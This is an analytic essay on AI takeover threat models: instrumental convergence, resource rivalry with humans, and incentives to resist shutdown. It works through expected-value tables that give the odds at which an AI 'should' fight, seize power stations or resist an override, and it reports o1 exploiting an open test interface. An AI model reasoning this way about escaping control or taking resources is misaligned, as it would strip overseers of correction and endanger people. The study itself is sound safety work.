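# When Would an AI Gain by Disempowering Humans? Resource Rivalry and Human Interference

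## What the question is, and the two routes to conflict

Human disempowerment by artificial intelligence means that people lose, against their will, the ability to decide what happens to them and their resources. Since the late 2000s, computer scientists and philosophers have debated whether an AI with no hostility to people could still have reason to disempower them, because they hold resources it could use or are able to stop it. Some think conflict is the likely default for a powerful AI. Others think an AI would usually achieve more of its goals by leaving people alone or making deals with them.

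A company might set an AI to work on a long project, such as a twenty-year search for proofs of open problems in mathematics. The search would go faster with more chips and electricity, but other people own most of the chips and power stations and use them for hospitals, heating and their own computing. The company's staff can also end the search at any time by cutting the power, retraining the AI for other work, or replacing it with a newer model.

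This AI has two separate grounds for conflict with people. One is resource rivalry, in which both want the same resource and whatever one uses is no longer available to the other. For example, electricity used to run a dialysis ward can't also power the AI's proof search. The other is human interference, which is people's ability to switch off, retrain, restrict or replace an AI, or to build a rival to it.

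Rivalry over resources and human interference can each occur without the other. If an AI had its own power station in a desert, with more electricity than its project could use, it would have no reason to compete with people for power, but the staff could still end the project. The staff would stop being a threat if nobody could reach the off switch, but hospitals would still be using electricity that the AI could use. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, mention both routes. They write that AIs might disempower people to limit their interference, and might seize resources that people rely on. They also warn that the means supposed to be useful for almost any goal are a mixed group, and that some may turn out to be universal while others do not. An argument that AIs would resist shutdown therefore does little to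 show that they would seize power stations.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. For the AI in the example, finding proofs is the final goal, while getting electricity and staying switched on are instrumental goals. The AI has a reason to keep running even if it doesn't fear death, because it would find fewer proofs if it stopped.

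The standard statement of this idea is *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, published in conference proceedings in 2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter, and said that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

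Omohundro's stock example, used in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot that values only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. If it believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist for good, and nothing in its goal counts against murder. The robot would also benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, so Omohundro thinks it would be motivated to break into computers and rob banks.

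The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim a more careful form and its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states that attaining certain instrumental goals would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation and resource acquisition. He thought an AI could want a very large amount of resources, because mature technology would let it turn almost any matter and energy into something it had a use for, including backup systems and defences. This links the two routes, since an AI that worries about interference has one more use for resources. Bostrom names both routes in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

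Bostrom hedged this claim more than many retellings do. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily may find that expansion isn't worth the effort. He also wrote that when several agents of similar power compete, strategic considerations complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understands.

Even if all of this is true, the usefulness of a resource to an AI does not by itself show that taking it from people is the best way to get it. The proof-searching AI could buy electricity with the proceeds of its results, ask its owners for a solar farm, or rewrite its own code to need less power. Omohundro's chess robot could enter tournaments for prize money, which would probably be easier than robbing banks for a machine that plays superb chess. It could also play so well that nobody wants to unplug it. Omohundro gave such options some attention. His list of ways to get what others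 hold runs from trade through manipulation and theft to domination and murder, and he observed that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm.

Bostrom's conclusion gives a condition under which an AI would turn on people. He imagines an AI that wants only to calculate decimals of pi. It might behave well as long as that was the best way to get more decimals, but it would turn on people once it expected more decimals from destroying them than from continuing to cooperate. The convergence thesis doesn't settle whether or when an AI would come to expect that.

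Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, reach the same condition in a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions and suppose that the AI values what happens in some of them but is indifferent to the region where people live. It acts in that region only to get resources it can use elsewhere, and it trades and cooperates as long as that gains it more resources than force would. They expect force to win if the AI becomes much more powerful than humanity as a whole. They base this expectation on their view of what such an AI could do in the real world. The model has no human players who bargain or fight back, and it accounts for other agents only by assuming that the AI can predict how its actions will turn out in the regions they occupy.

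### What counts as disempowerment

One quick argument skips the comparison: AIs will gain power, whatever power one party gains another loses, so people will lose power. The philosopher Adam Bales thinks this argument rests on an ambiguity. His paper *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* separates power to do things, the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, from power over others, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power to do many things with the resulting wealth, and the patients gain some too. Illegitimate power over someone, by contrast, comes at another person's expense. The convergence thesis, which is that money, energy and computing help an agent reach its goals, concerns power to do things. An agent can have more of these resources without anyone else having less.

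The quick argument therefore fails, though Bales shows how to repair it. An AI gathering resources might deprive people of them by stealing them or by using up a limited stock. Or it might seek power over people, to direct their labour or to keep them from threatening what it has. Apart from directing labour, these are again resource rivalry and human interference.

Even power over others need not disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. The definition at the start includes the words "against their will" to exclude cases where people consent. If people sold an AI most of the world's electricity in bargains they understood and the AI kept, it would have enormous power to do things, but nobody would have been disempowered in this sense. Takeover is the extreme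 case of disempowerment, in which AI systems seize effectively all power by means other than trades with humans that both parties honoured.

Discussions of AI risk often fail to distinguish between dispossession, loss of control and death, though an argument that one of them will happen gives weaker support for the others. Dispossession means that people lose resources. The AI in the example might divert electricity from the hospitals while the staff could still shut it down if they acted in time. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop the AI, or can no longer shape what happens to their society. The same AI might copy itself onto machines that the staff cannot reach, without taking any power station from its owner. Bales describes a case in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there while AI systems build a civilisation across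 the rest of the galaxy. He calls this disenfranchisement because people have no say in the broad course of events, but he leaves it somewhat open whether the word "disempowerment" fits.

It takes a further argument to show that an AI would kill humans rather than only disempower them. An AI that wants to avoid being shut down has a reason to stop humans from shutting it down, but killing everyone who might try is only one way to do that, and would probably take a lot of resources. An AI that wanted all the sunlight reaching the Earth would leave people unable to live, whether or not it aimed to kill them. So extinction follows more readily from an extreme version of resource rivalry than from a wish to avoid shutdown. Humans could also lose power gradually without any AI aiming at it. Bales notes, for instance, that widespread use of AI might make the world too complex for people to understand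 and steer.

### When taking power would pay

Bostrom's condition becomes easier to use if its parts are written out. For an AI that chooses by expected results, taking power pays only if

(chance of success × value of success) + (chance of failure × value of failure) − cost of conflict > value of cooperation.

All values are measured by the AI's own goal, so the example counts them in proofs. The value of failure is what the AI still achieves if it tries to take power and loses, which may be nothing if people respond by deleting it. The cost of conflict is everything the attempt uses up or destroys, whether or not it succeeds: chips, power lines, and the work that people would otherwise have done for the AI. The value of cooperation is what the AI expects to achieve if it leaves human control in place and works or trades within it, allowing for the risk that somebody switches it off halfway.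 Human welfare isn't counted because the AI is indifferent, meaning that its goals give human welfare no weight, positive or negative. If the AI cared about people, harm to them would reduce the value of success.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI expects to find 70 proofs if it cooperates, 100 if it seizes power, and none if it tries and fails. The conflict would also lose it the equivalent of 5 proofs, whether or not it succeeds. With a 60% chance of success, trying to take power is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 5 = 55 proofs, so cooperation is better. The two options are equal when the chance of success is (70 + 5) ÷ 100, or 75%. Changing one figure at a time gives the following.

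| Situation | Value of success | Value of cooperation | Value of trying, at 60% | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 70 | 55 | above 75% |
| Staff are as likely as not to end the project before it yields anything | 100 | 35 | 55 | above 40% |
| Seized power stations would double the output | 200 | 70 | 115 | above 37.5% |
| Cooperation already achieves nearly everything | 100 | 98 | 55 | no chance is enough |

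Human interference lowers the value of cooperation to the AI, and resource rivalry raises the value of successfully disempowering humans. Either is enough to reverse the AI's choice in this example, even though the AI is no stronger than before. In the last row, the AI would do worse by disempowering humans even if it were certain to succeed, because success is worth 95 and cooperation is worth 98. An AI with a satiable goal, one that modest resources almost fully achieve, could easily be in that position.

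In practice, the figures are linked. Staff who watch an AI closely and can shut it down quickly lower what it expects from cooperation, but they also lower its chance of winning. In the second row, if that chance fell from 60% to 30%, the value of trying would fall from 55 to 25, and cooperation would again be the better choice. Tighter control could therefore make an AI either more or less inclined to fight. The inequality also compares a single attempt with lasting cooperation, so it leaves out the possibility that a real AI might cooperate now and reconsider when it is stronger.

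### The positions, and where they part

Five positions dominate the debate, and most of them amount to a claim about one or two of these terms.

- Human-held resources are worth taking. The value of success far exceeds anything an AI could get by agreement, a view that Eliezer Yudkowsky compressed into the remark that people are made of atoms an AI could use for something else.
- Human interference is worth removing. While people can shut an AI down or change its goals, cooperation is worth little to it, as with the chess robot and its roboticist.
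- Humans are cheap to spare. What people need is a tiny share of what an advanced AI could reach, so taking it adds almost nothing.
- Compromise and trade beat conflict. Bales points out that war can be costly even for the victor, that people would retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, and that trade can itself make the other party less of a threat.
- What is useful is not always pursued. An AI may not choose its actions by this comparison at all.

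People who accept the same inequality still disagree about what to put into it, and much of the disagreement is about four matters. One is whether a bargain between humans and AIs would hold. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law the two sides are probably in a prisoner's dilemma: whatever the other does, each does best by permanently disempowering or destroying it, although the conflict would hurt both. They propose changing the payoffs by giving AIs the right to make contracts and hold property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubts that a legal order among AIs would protect people, because human law protects animals only as far as human values happen to require.

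Another consideration is the AI's capability advantage, meaning how far its power to prevail in a conflict exceeds that of humans. This determines both its chance of winning and how much it would lose by fighting. How far ahead the AI looks also matters, since an early conflict may benefit it only over a very long future. The last consideration is how much anyone can infer from the behaviour of present AI systems, in tests and in use, about what more capable ones would do.

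## The case that human-held resources are worth taking

The remark about atoms comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that an AI without friendly goals neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." He was imagining an AI far beyond any that exists now. It has molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things atom by atom, and nobody can stop it from rearranging all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. It doesn't need robot armies or blackmail. People die because they and everything they live on are part of that matter.

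Caplan (2016), an economist replying to Yudkowsky, reproduced a later version of the argument in which the AI wants only to make paperclips. If this AI leaves a person alive, it forgoes whatever it could have made with that person's atoms. That loss can be real and still be far too small to affect a decision, so the argument's strength depends on how much people and their surroundings would be worth to an AI.

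### What the argument assumes

Taking resources from people makes sense for an AI that can always use more, gives no weight to what happens to people, and is able to win.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost any advanced AI to have at least one goal that it can't completely fulfil. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, illustrates this with human wants. People will fight for air when they run out, but hardly anyone hoards oxygen cylinders at home. The wish to make the world better has no such limit, so a person with both wants always has a use for more resources. The same would be true of an AI with a hundred goals if just one of them could never be fully satisfied. Even a goal that looks complete may leave an AI with a use for more resources. An AI that wanted a particular car to be red could spend more energy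 making sure that it was red, and build defences in case anyone tried to paint it blue.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that the way companies build AI tends to make it more driven. Training on hard problems rewards systems that check their work, backtrack and try again. His example is o1, a 2024 model that OpenAI tested on a computer-security exercise. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but the program had failed to start. It scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky also thinks an easygoing AI would be less profitable, so companies would go on to build more driven ones.

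The exercise is good evidence of persistence but weak evidence of an open-ended goal. The model was trying to get one piece of text, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it sought the machines for any other purpose. Yudkowsky separately argues that an AI aiming only for a good-enough result might build a successor that never stops, or rewrite its own code that way, because this would also deliver a good-enough result. That makes the plan acceptable to the AI, but not more attractive than doing the job and stopping.

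A further difficulty is that an AI can always prefer more resources without being willing to fight for them. Suppose r units of resources are worth r ÷ (1 + r) to an AI, so that more always helps but the value never quite reaches 1. With 9 units it already has a value of 0.9. If defeat would leave it with nothing, it would need a better than 90% chance of winning to justify a fight, even if victory would bring unlimited resources. Suppose instead that r units are simply worth r to a second AI, and that victory would take it from 9 units to 9,000. If defeat would again leave it with nothing, it should fight if its chance of winning is better than one in a thousand. Both AIs have a goal they can never completely fulfil, but the first would leave people alone unless victory were close to certain.

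The second assumption, indifference, requires neither greed nor malice, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, another page of the supplement. They usually compare it to how people treat other apes. Almost nobody hates chimpanzees and many people try to protect them, but both species are endangered because people also want land and timber. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) makes the same point with orangutans.

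The example of the apes shows that a powerful species can ruin a weaker one without meaning to, but it is less useful for judging how indifferent an AI would be. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods shape what an AI does without giving engineers much control over its underlying goals, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if those goals fit human flourishing in all circumstances. Even if they are right, the AI might still give people some weight, and a very small weight might be enough if it had to give up very little to spare them.

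Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than any human at almost every mental task, would win a conflict with humanity. They compare humanity's position to that of a person playing a strong chess program, where nobody can predict the program's moves but everybody knows it will win. They add that even an AI on the level of a moderately gifted human would have large advantages, since it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster and work without rest. In terms of the inequality for when an AI gains by taking power, they put the chance of success close to 1 and the losses from conflict close to 0. If they are right, even a modest gain would be enough to make taking power worthwhile. A review in Lawfare says their book leaves the outcome of such a conflict an open question.

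### Why the AI need not choose between the Sun and the Earth

Many people reply that Earth has only a tiny share of the solar system's energy, so an AI with spacecraft could mine asteroids and collect sunlight far from here without bothering anyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares attribute a view of this kind to the physicist Frank Tipler, who thinks resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone.

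Soares answered in 2023 that an indifferent AI can use both the Sun and the biosphere, meaning all the living things on Earth. Although the Sun has more energy, the AI will also want the biosphere's energy if collecting it takes less energy than it yields, and Soares thinks it plainly does. People likewise clear forests while keeping the farmland they already have.

He also says the AI would have a reason to hurry, because space is expanding and distant galaxies are steadily moving out of reach. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would lose some with every delay. Extra energy at the start could speed up its thinking, engineering or probes, letting it reach galaxies it would otherwise miss.

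In the short run, though, an AI with a limited number of robots has to choose between uses for them, such as felling trees or building solar panels. Harvesting the biosphere is then worthwhile only if it gains the AI more than the best other use of the same robots, which is a stricter test than Soares's. The stricter test stops mattering once robots can build more robots and the AI has run out of better work for them. A patient AI would harvest the Earth eventually, and Soares adds that it might do so sooner because people could build a second superintelligence.

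### A formal model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares formalize the same point in a model with separate regions. The AI has a set of resources, which can include technology as well as matter and energy. At each step it divides them among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has put there. An action changes the region's state and may use up resources, return them or yield new ones. The AI scores the final state of each region and chooses the sequence of actions that leads to the highest total.

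The AI is indifferent to a region, such as the one where people live, if it gives every possible state of that region the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and produces some new ones. They have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

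Their central theorem runs as follows. Let u be the best score that the AI can reach in the other regions without any additional resources. Suppose that a cheap lunch in the human region would supply the AI with what it needs to score more than u, and would draw only on resources that it wasn't using elsewhere. Then every optimal plan includes getting something from the human region. They extend this to an AI that cares somewhat about the region. If Δu is the difference, by the AI's own scoring, between the best and the worst that could happen there, the result still holds as long as

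score elsewhere with the new resources > u + Δu.

Suppose power from the human region would raise the proof-searching AI's output from 70 proofs to 100. If the difference between the best and worst fate of that region mattered to the AI as much as 10 proofs, it would still take the power, because 100 is more than 70 plus 10. If the difference mattered as much as 40 proofs, the theorem would no longer apply, although the AI might still take something. The AI leaves a region alone only if collecting resources there yields no net gain, if it has no use for them, or if it cares enough about the region to forgo them.

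"Getting something" covers any action that leaves the AI with new resources, including buying electricity, seizing a power station, or picking up a single useful stone. The conclusion therefore implies nothing about how much the AI takes or the condition in which it leaves the inhabitants.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the more drastic conclusion with a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells that hold a 0 or a 1. The AI can burn a cell, which yields one unit of energy and permanently scrambles the cell. It can also use one unit of energy to switch a cell from 0 to 1 or back. Its score is the number of 1s in the regions it cares about. Suppose the AI is indifferent to the human region, which reads 0110, and a region it cares about reads 0000. The best plan is to burn all four human cells and use the energy to turn the other region into 1111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares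 prove that, if there are enough 0s elsewhere, every optimal plan burns all the cells in the human region or all but one.

People can lose the pattern they want in their region even if the AI cares about that region. Suppose they want it to stay 0110, but the AI wants it to contain 1s and has nothing else to draw on. The AI would burn the first 0 and use the energy to change the last 0 to a 1, leaving a scrambled cell and three 1s.

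But the rules of the Bit Universe guarantee this result. Burning a cell always yields energy, requires no resources and meets no opposition. The general model has no human players either, since the next state of a region depends only on its present state and on what the AI does. People can resist only as hard rock resists a miner, by making an action consume more than it yields. In that case there is no cheap lunch, and the theorem doesn't apply. They can affect other regions only by reducing the AI's resources. Delay does the AI no harm, since only the final state counts. The AI also always finds the best plan, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that a real system with limited computing power might not.

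The model therefore supports the claim that an AI's indifference to people does not protect them if taking their resources is profitable. It does not establish whether taking those resources is profitable when people fight back, or how much an AI could gain.

### What bodies and forests are worth

Human bodies make up about one part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass. There are about 8.2 billion people, and if their average mass, counting children, is about 50 kilograms, their bodies total about 400 million tonnes. The Earth's mass is 6 × 10²¹ tonnes. Human bodies consist mainly of oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which an AI could get from air, rock and seawater.

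Human bodies would also be a poor source of fuel. One body stores very roughly 500 million joules of chemical energy, mostly in fat, so all living humans together hold about 4 × 10¹⁸ joules. The Earth receives that much energy from the Sun in less than half a minute.

The biosphere as a whole holds far more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Robert Freitas's 2000 estimate that an average square metre of land carries on the order of 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter. They put the sunlight falling on a square metre at around 10⁷ joules a day. Soares wrote in 2023 that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on it, but he warned that he was recalling the figure and hadn't done the calculation for years.

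His figure is reasonable as a rough estimate. Sunlight at ground level averages about 185 watts per square metre over day, night and the seasons, or 1.6 × 10⁷ joules a day. Freitas's 10⁸ joules, the energy in five or six kilograms of dry wood, equals about six days of that sunlight. If the AI needs electricity, the ratio is close to ten, because solar panels convert about a fifth of the light and a power station converts about a third of the heat from burning wood. Rainforest would yield much more per square metre than this average, and desert almost nothing.

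However, Soares is comparing a store of energy with a continuing supply. An AI can burn a forest only once, whereas solar panels on the same ground would produce more energy than the fire within two weeks and keep working for decades. For all the land on Earth, about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres, the estimate comes to 1.5 × 10²² joules. That equals 24 years of the world's present energy use, about one day of the sunlight that strikes the Earth, or 40 millionths of a second of the Sun's total output.

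The biosphere is worth less to an AI the more powerful the AI becomes, which weakens Soares's argument about speed. An AI that already collected all the sunlight striking the Earth would gain about a day's worth of energy by burning every living thing. An AI with no more energy than humanity has now could in theory gain decades' worth, but it would also be less able to harvest the world's forests against opposition. Known reserves of coal, oil and gas hold more energy than the biosphere and are much easier to burn.

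### How people could die as a side effect

These figures are little reassurance if people would die from what an AI does to their surroundings, and Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on this version of the argument. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." The Argument's review of the book, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists this among its explicit premises. The supplement applies it even to an AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems. It would still begin on Earth, and stripping the planet might be its most direct way of reaching the rest.

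People depend on land that gets sunlight and on a tolerable climate, and a large enough industry would take away one or the other. The world now uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. An AI could increase this with solar panels, which occupy land, or with nuclear fission or fusion, which heat the planet. Most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the ground in any case. Heat from a reactor is additional, and the Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. A warmer planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth would warm until the extra heat could escape. At present it radiates into space as if it had a temperature of 255 kelvins (−18 °C), which is colder than the ground because much of the radiation leaves from high in the atmosphere. If f is the extra heat as a fraction of the 122,000 terawatts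 of sunlight that the Earth absorbs, then

warming in °C = 255 × ((1 + f)^¼ − 1).

| Doublings of present energy use | Terawatts | Share of all land needed, if solar panels supply everything | Warming, if reactors supply everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.01 °C |
| 5 | 640 | 12% | 0.3 °C |
| 7 | 2,560 | 46% | 1.3 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 93% | 2.6 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | more than there is | 10 °C |
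| 12.6 | 122,000 | more than there is | 48 °C |

After 12.6 doublings, energy use would be about 6,100 times today's level and would equal the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. The average surface temperature, now about 15 °C, would then be above 60 °C. The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the warming would probably be greater at every level. Farming would suffer several doublings earlier. With growth of 2% a year, energy use doubles every 35 years and would reach this level in about 440 years. If machines that build more machines doubled it every year, it would take less than 13 years.

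An AI couldn't avoid the problem by devoting its energy to computing, because practically all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat. Better chips do more computing with each joule, so *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) oversimplifies when it treats waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computation. But an AI with an open-ended goal would have reason to use the saved energy to run more chips.

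The AI would also have a selfish reason to limit the heating. Computers and power stations work better in cool surroundings, and at some point building in space would be cheaper than building on a hot planet. But the AI's machines could probably tolerate much higher temperatures than crops can, so an AI that considered only its own equipment would probably limit the heating too late to protect people.

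Industry in space would spare the Earth's land and climate at first, but could eventually block its sunlight. Soares expects the Earth to freeze when an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. Yudkowsky notes that the Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so the AI would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. He thinks an indifferent AI wouldn't give up even that much.

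The Earth might not freeze. Collectors inside its orbit would have to give off about as much energy as they absorbed, so the Earth would still receive a good deal of infrared radiation unless the AI sent that energy elsewhere. But plants can't grow on infrared, so harvests would fail at any temperature. The AI would reach the limits on land and heat long before this, since capturing the Sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings of present energy use.

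### Which resources people and an AI would compete for

An AI that depends on an economy like today's would mostly want chips, electricity and money. People and their companies hold nearly all of these, so the AI would be competing with them, but that gives it little reason to kill anyone. Chips wear out, and making new ones takes mines, factories and specialists in many countries. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its whole supply chain would risk destroying itself. Until then, if it couldn't get what it wanted by trade, it would gain more from theft, fraud or taking control of the companies that own the equipment than from killing people.

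Human labour stops protecting people once machines can mine, build and repair everything an AI needs. The AI and humans would then compete for the Earth's surface and its capacity to shed heat. On the figures above, this competition becomes severe after seven or eight doublings of energy use, when solar panels would need between half and nearly all of the land. The AI could harm people without wanting any of their personal belongings, because a field under solar panels grows little food and the Earth can't shed tens of thousands of extra terawatts without its climate changing. An indifferent AI that could reach this point without serious opposition would have a reason to keep expanding, so people would need more than its indifference to protect them.

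Human bodies are hardly ever worth competing for. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, read literally, would apply only to an AI that had almost run out of other matter.

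## The case that human interference is worth removing

An AI with its own power station in the desert would have no use for anyone else's electricity, but its staff could still end the project. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The argument from interference therefore applies even when resources aren't scarce, as long as people can stop the AI and doing so would keep it from reaching its goal.

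Some kinds of interference set back an AI's goal more than others. Shutdown ends the proof search in the earlier example. Retraining leaves a working system on the same machines, but that system might now design furniture instead of searching for proofs. If the AI's only goal is for proofs to be found, and a newer model would find more of them, being replaced by that model advances the goal. The AI has reason to protect itself only as far as its goal depends on it.

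### What a small yearly risk adds up to

Suppose the AI is working on a single proof that takes ten years, and half a proof is worth nothing. Each year there is a 5% chance that people override the project, because the budget has run out, because the AI makes them nervous, or because they have a better use for the chips. The chance that the project survives all ten years is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A risk that looks minor in any one year reduces the AI's expected payoff by 40% over ten years. The loss is smaller if results arrive steadily. An AI that finds proofs at an even rate and gets credit for each completed year can expect to complete about 7.6 years of work out of ten.

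Whether the AI should resist depends on how much resisting would use up and how likely it is to work. Suppose the finished proof is worth 100, a failed attempt to resist leaves the AI with nothing, and the attempt uses up 5 whether or not it works. The figures below assume that success would completely remove the risk of an override.

| Length of the task | Yearly chance of an override | Chance of finishing without resisting | Chance of success needed to justify resisting |
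|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 95% | no chance is enough |
| 10 years | 1% | 90% | above 95% |
| 10 years | 5% | 60% | above 65% |
| 10 years | 20% | 11% | above 16% |
| 50 years | 5% | 8% | above 13% |

An AI with a short task has almost nothing to gain from a fight, even if its owners are fairly likely to interrupt it. An AI with the same owners and a fifty-year task would do better to fight with a one-in-seven chance of winning, unless it values distant years much less than near ones.

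These figures overstate the value of resistance because they count the AI as safe after a single success. An AI that escaped the control of one company's staff would still have to deal with governments, other companies and any AI systems they control. The figures also leave out less drastic ways to reduce the risk. If good work and clear progress reports would bring the yearly chance of an override down from 5% to 1%, the AI would need a 95% chance of winning before a fight made sense. The owners might also agree to limit their use of the off switch in return for something, if each side could trust the other.

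### When correction is worth having

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, a preprint with a single author, states the incentive in a general form. Let X* be what the AI expects to achieve if nobody ever overrides it, v the chance that somebody does, and L the loss it expects in that case. What it can expect in total is then

X* − vL.

With the ten-year proof, this is 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 60. If L is positive, a higher chance of an override leaves the AI with less, whatever its goal, so it would benefit from a lower chance. This gives it a reason to act only if it has a way of lowering the chance that would gain it more than it loses.

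Clark admits that the claim is close to true by definition once its conditions are met, so the conditions deserve more attention than the formula. The goal has to require the AI's continued operation. An AI that can hand its task to someone else, or start a process that runs by itself, may lose nothing when people switch it off. The goal also can't be human welfare itself. Finally, the comparison holds fixed whatever people supply to the AI, which matters because those who can cut its power often also provide it.

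The most important condition is that the AI sees no value in being corrected. Correction could show the AI that it has misunderstood its goal, and it could also help an AI that has no doubts about its goal but sometimes makes mistakes in pursuing it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an error in the AI's proof-checking software will ruin the ten-year project. Its overseers would catch four out of five such errors, but there is also a 10% chance that they will end the project for unrelated reasons. The project's chance of success is 70% without oversight and 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 85%, with it. This AI is better off with its overseers, even though it is indifferent to them.

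That protection probably weakens as AI improves. People can catch the mistakes of a system about as good at mathematics as they are, but a much better system would expect to make few errors that people could recognize.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a broader difficulty. An AI may have many goals, and what helps with one need not help with the whole set. If the AI wants proofs but also wants people to get their way, avoiding shutdown would help with the first goal and damage the second. Whether it resists then depends on how much weight it gives each goal, which the argument for self-preservation doesn't address. An indifferent AI has no such conflict, so Thorstad's point bears on how many AIs would be indifferent but doesn't change the incentive of those that are.

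### The off-switch game

Even an AI that cares what people want may be unsafe, depending on how sure it is that it knows what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot has thought of an action. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The robot aims only to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know U and has only beliefs about how likely different values are.

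What the robot gains by waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible, and π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U. The first part of the formula is the value of waiting, and max(E[U], 0) is the value of acting at once or switching off, whichever is better. The robot should wait if Δ is positive.

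Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance its owner would be glad (+10) and a 40% chance she would be sorry (−10). Throwing them out without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks, and she always knows what is good for her, it throws them out only when she would be glad, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. So Δ is 6 − 2 = 4. The robot gains by leaving her the switch because it learns from her decision whether she would be glad to lose the papers.

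The next table shows what happens when the robot becomes more confident, and when the owner gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

| Robot's confidence that she wants them gone | Act at once | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If the owner never errs, asking her is never worse for the robot than acting on its own, though the benefit shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. If she can err, a confident robot does better to ignore her. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as they are here, the robot should defer only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car is nearly certain what it should do and the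 toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C).

P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how much more willing she becomes to allow an action as its value to her rises. Uncertainty favours deferring only if her decisions follow her interests. If she pressed the off switch at random, π′ would be zero, and her oversight would be no more useful to the robot than a random power failure.

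An AI whose only goal is to find proofs usually has no more reason to defer to people who would switch it off than to lightning that would do the same. Their decision to switch it off may be excellent evidence of what they want, but what they want doesn't affect how many proofs it finds. Uncertainty about human wishes gives an AI a reason to defer only if it already aims to satisfy them. The off-switch game therefore shows a possible way to design a safer AI, but offers no protection from an indifferent one.

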